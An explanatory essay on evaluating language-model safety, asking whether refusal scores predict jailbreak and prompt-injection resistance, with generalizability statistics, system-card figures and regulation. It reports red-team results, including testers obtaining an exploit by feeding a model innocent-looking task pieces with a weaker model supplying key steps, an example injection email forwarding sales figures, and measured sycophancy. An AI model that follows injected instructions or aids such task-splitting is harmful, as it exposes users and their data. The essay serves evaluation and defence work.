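Ranking models by resistance is easier than determining how resistant each one is. If three models have attack success rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% on one test and 10%, 20% and 40% on another, their ranking is the same on both. But a company might accept the first set of rates for an email assistant and reject the second.

To predict a model's rate on the second test, the buyer needs the average and spread of rates on that test as well as the correlation. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models. For a model one standard deviation safer than average on refusal, a correlation of 0.72, the strongest of the three, gives a predicted jailbreak rate of 20 − 7.2, or 12.8%. The standard deviation of the prediction error is 10 × √(1 − 0.72²), or about 7 points, so the 95%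 range runs from roughly zero to 26%.

A small direct test is usually more useful than a proxy, although making its attacks representative is the hard part. Suppose that injection success rates have the same average and spread, and that the buyer tries 50 representative injections on each model. Chance would add an error of about 5.7 points to each measured rate, and the measured rates would correlate with the true ones at about 0.87. With ten injections, the correlation would still be about 0.62, well above any obtained from the refusal data.

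A model's injection success rate also varies with the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result alone would have been a poor guide to the model's resistance to injection in the graphical interface.

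### How well does an average over several tests generalize?

Any one test can mislead, so an obvious remedy is to average several. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, estimates how consistent such an average would be if researchers swapped the tests for others of the same kind. It splits the variation in scores into parts: differences in how safe the models are overall, differences in how hard the tests are overall, and interactions, where some models do unusually well or badly on particular tests. Only the interactions can change the models' ranking from one test to another.

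In the simplest case, with only models and benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

where V_model is the variance between models' overall levels, V_interaction is the variance of the interaction (including random error), and n is the number of benchmarks in the average. If V_model is 4 and V_interaction is 16, G is 0.2 for one benchmark, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. G is roughly the correlation we should expect between two averages that use different, randomly chosen sets of n benchmarks.

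*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied this method to six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It tested each model alone and inside three "scaffolds", programs that organise a model's work. One let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, one added a critic that reviewed its answer, and one, called map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer. The tests produced 60,112 scored evaluations across four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and over-refusal.

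The coefficient for the average of all these tests was 0.251. If that figure were exact, the formula for pairs implies that two such averages made from different benchmarks and scaffolds would agree on which of two models was safer only about 58% of the time. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. One reason it is so wide is that the estimate rests on only five models, because the calculation needs complete data and Gemini had no usable sycophancy results. The estimate also varies a lot with the choice of analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that allows missing data, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

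More tests would make the average more stable, and Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. But even a perfectly stable average would show a model's typical level across the tests, not how well it does on any one of them. A buyer worried about hostile emails would still need a separate score for injection resistance.

This study is indirect evidence about refusal, jailbreaks and injections. It had no jailbreak or injection tests, and only 125 of the 500 prompts in its over-refusal benchmark were harmful requests that the model should have refused. Its most useful lesson here may be how much a score depends on the form of the question. Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions, once as multiple choice and once in open-ended form:

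| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher when the questions had no answer options. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that grading can shift safety scores considerably. The order of the models also changed, with GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 the least sycophantic in open-ended answers.

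Scaffolds had little effect on average, apart from map-reduce, which lowered the combined safety rate by 7.3 points. But effects varied widely between models. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same questions. Since a sycophancy score doesn't reliably carry over to the same questions in a new scaffold, a chat refusal score seems unlikely to reliably predict injection resistance.

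### What developers report

Developers' own reports keep the behaviours apart. Anthropic publishes a long "system card" of test results with each major model. Its newest covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the review by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through harmlessness, the safety of agents and prompt injection under separate headings. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows what such a separation looks like in numbers. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so each pair has a single row here:

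| Model | Harmless responses to plain harmful requests, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai | Malicious coding requests refused | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 99.5% | 90.7% | 85.7% |

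All four columns measure direct refusal, but they rank the models differently. Opus 5 refused the smallest share of malicious coding requests and the largest share of malicious computer-use tasks. The 5.1 model was the worst of the four on plain requests without a system prompt, but it nearly tied for first on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Those instructions cut its rate of harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic attributes most of the 5.1 model's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the 5.1 model often declined the request but then gave details meant to reduce harm. The grading was deliberately strict about such answers.

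The jailbreak results in the same card come from a different kind of test, in which outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, mostly in cybersecurity. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions its testers got an exploit by giving Fable 5.1 innocent-looking pieces of the task and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information for two.

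The 5.3% rate of harmful help on plain requests can't be meaningfully compared with the 1% rate under attack, because the plain requests went to the model without its production safeguards, the attacks had to get past those safeguards, and the questions were different.

The injection tests used another arrangement, in which an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer when a safeguard blocked a request to Fable 5.1. Anthropic kept this fallback because customers will encounter it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of the card, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the fallback model. Including the fallback is a sensible way to measure the product's safety, but a researcher who paired that injection score with the refusal score in the table would partly be correlating one model's refusals with another model's resistance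 to injection.

The card for Opus 5 gives a cleaner comparison between two releases. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmful requests and related tests. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's injection test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Someone looking only at the refusal results would have missed that improvement. The article also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

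OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 also had separate sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave its automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than as absolute rates, so they can show whether Google's model improved but not how it compares with other companies' models.

### Why these figures can't simply be correlated

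It would be tempting to collect every developer's refusal and injection figures and compute the correlation that the research literature lacks. The trouble is that each developer writes its own prompts, applies its own usage policy, picks its own grader and decides how many attempts the attacker gets. For a model from developer k, the published scores are really

published refusal = true refusal + a_k

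published injection resistance = true injection resistance + b_k

where a_k and b_k are the effects of that developer's tests. If some companies use strict graders and hard attacks throughout, a_k and b_k will both be low for them, and the published scores will correlate even if the true ones don't. If a company has a hard refusal test and an easy injection test, the error can go the other way. With a few models per company and different tests at each, no statistical adjustment can separate a company's models from its tests.

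Comparing models within one company avoids part of this problem, but the tests also change over time. Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. A comparison of Claude models therefore has to use scores from a single card, which limits it to four or five models.

Educational testers handle a similar problem by giving some of the same questions to everyone. Developers could similarly run the same few open models through their private tests. If one open model resisted 90% of injections in one company's test and 70% in another's, readers would know that the second test was harder for that model, but not whether the gap would be the same for other models. Shared outside tests are better still, if every developer uses the same attacks, the same number of attempts and a clearly stated set of safeguards.

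### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. It starts from serious risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Companies that sign it agree to assess each risk with up-to-date evaluations and to make their safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaks.

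The code therefore calls for more than a refusal score, but not for a separate score for each of the three behaviours, and it has no rule allowing one score to substitute for another. It also calls for evaluations that are valid outside the test setting. A developer using refusal results as evidence of injection resistance would presumably have to show that models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other, which the published correlations don't show.

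An ordinary injection, such as an email that makes an assistant forward the sales figures, doesn't fit easily under any of the code's four risks. It fits better under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which require "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". That wording doesn't specify which tests to use.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new model, but it doesn't prescribe particular benchmarks. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the Californian law and the European code. NIST AI 800-2, a US federal guidance document, covers automated benchmark tests. Gringras proposes extending it so that evaluators report both multiple-choice and open-ended results.

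### The case for a single summary score

A summary score is useful because few buyers will read a 200-page card for every model on their list. Without one, the rest may just use the first number they see, which is often a refusal rate. An average of several tests is also less noisy than any one of them. And a low score on a public index might push a developer to fix weaknesses that it could otherwise mention only in an appendix.

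Gringras argues that a single score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, and cites his coefficient of 0.251. On its own, the coefficient is weaker evidence than it seems, because its interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which is as compatible with a good summary score as with a worthless one. His benchmarks also weren't chosen to form an index of resistance to misuse.

The weights are a more serious problem, and it would remain even if every test were perfectly reliable. Suppose model A fails on 1% of plain harmful requests, 10% of jailbreaks and 2% of injections, while model B fails on 5%, 20% and 0.5%. Two companies are choosing between them. One runs an email assistant that will receive 10 plain harmful requests, 10 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 injections a month. The other runs a public chatbot that reads no outside material and will receive 1,000 plain harmful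 requests and 100 jailbreak attempts a month.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, equal weights | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Expected failures a month, email assistant | 21.1 | 7.5 |
| Expected failures a month, public chatbot | 20 | 70 |

The average favours A, which is the better choice for the chatbot but not for the email assistant. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, so a 1% success rate could compromise ten users at once, whereas a failed refusal usually helps only the one person who asked.

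No fixed set of weights can suit both companies, but each could sensibly build its own summary from its own traffic and costs. To do that, they need the separate rates. Gringras proposes that developers publish a grid with a row for each safety behaviour and a column for each way of deploying the model. They would also publish the "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine. It is the average number of cases a deployment handles for each extra unsafe response, compared with using the model directly. In his study, the number for map-reduce was 14.

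A public index could keep some of the convenience of a single score by setting a minimum for each behaviour and reporting a model's weakest result against those minimums. A high refusal score could no longer make up for poor injection resistance. Someone would still have to choose the minimums, and a model with one narrow weakness might look worse than it is for a company whose product never exposes that weakness, such as the chatbot company, whose model would never encounter injections.
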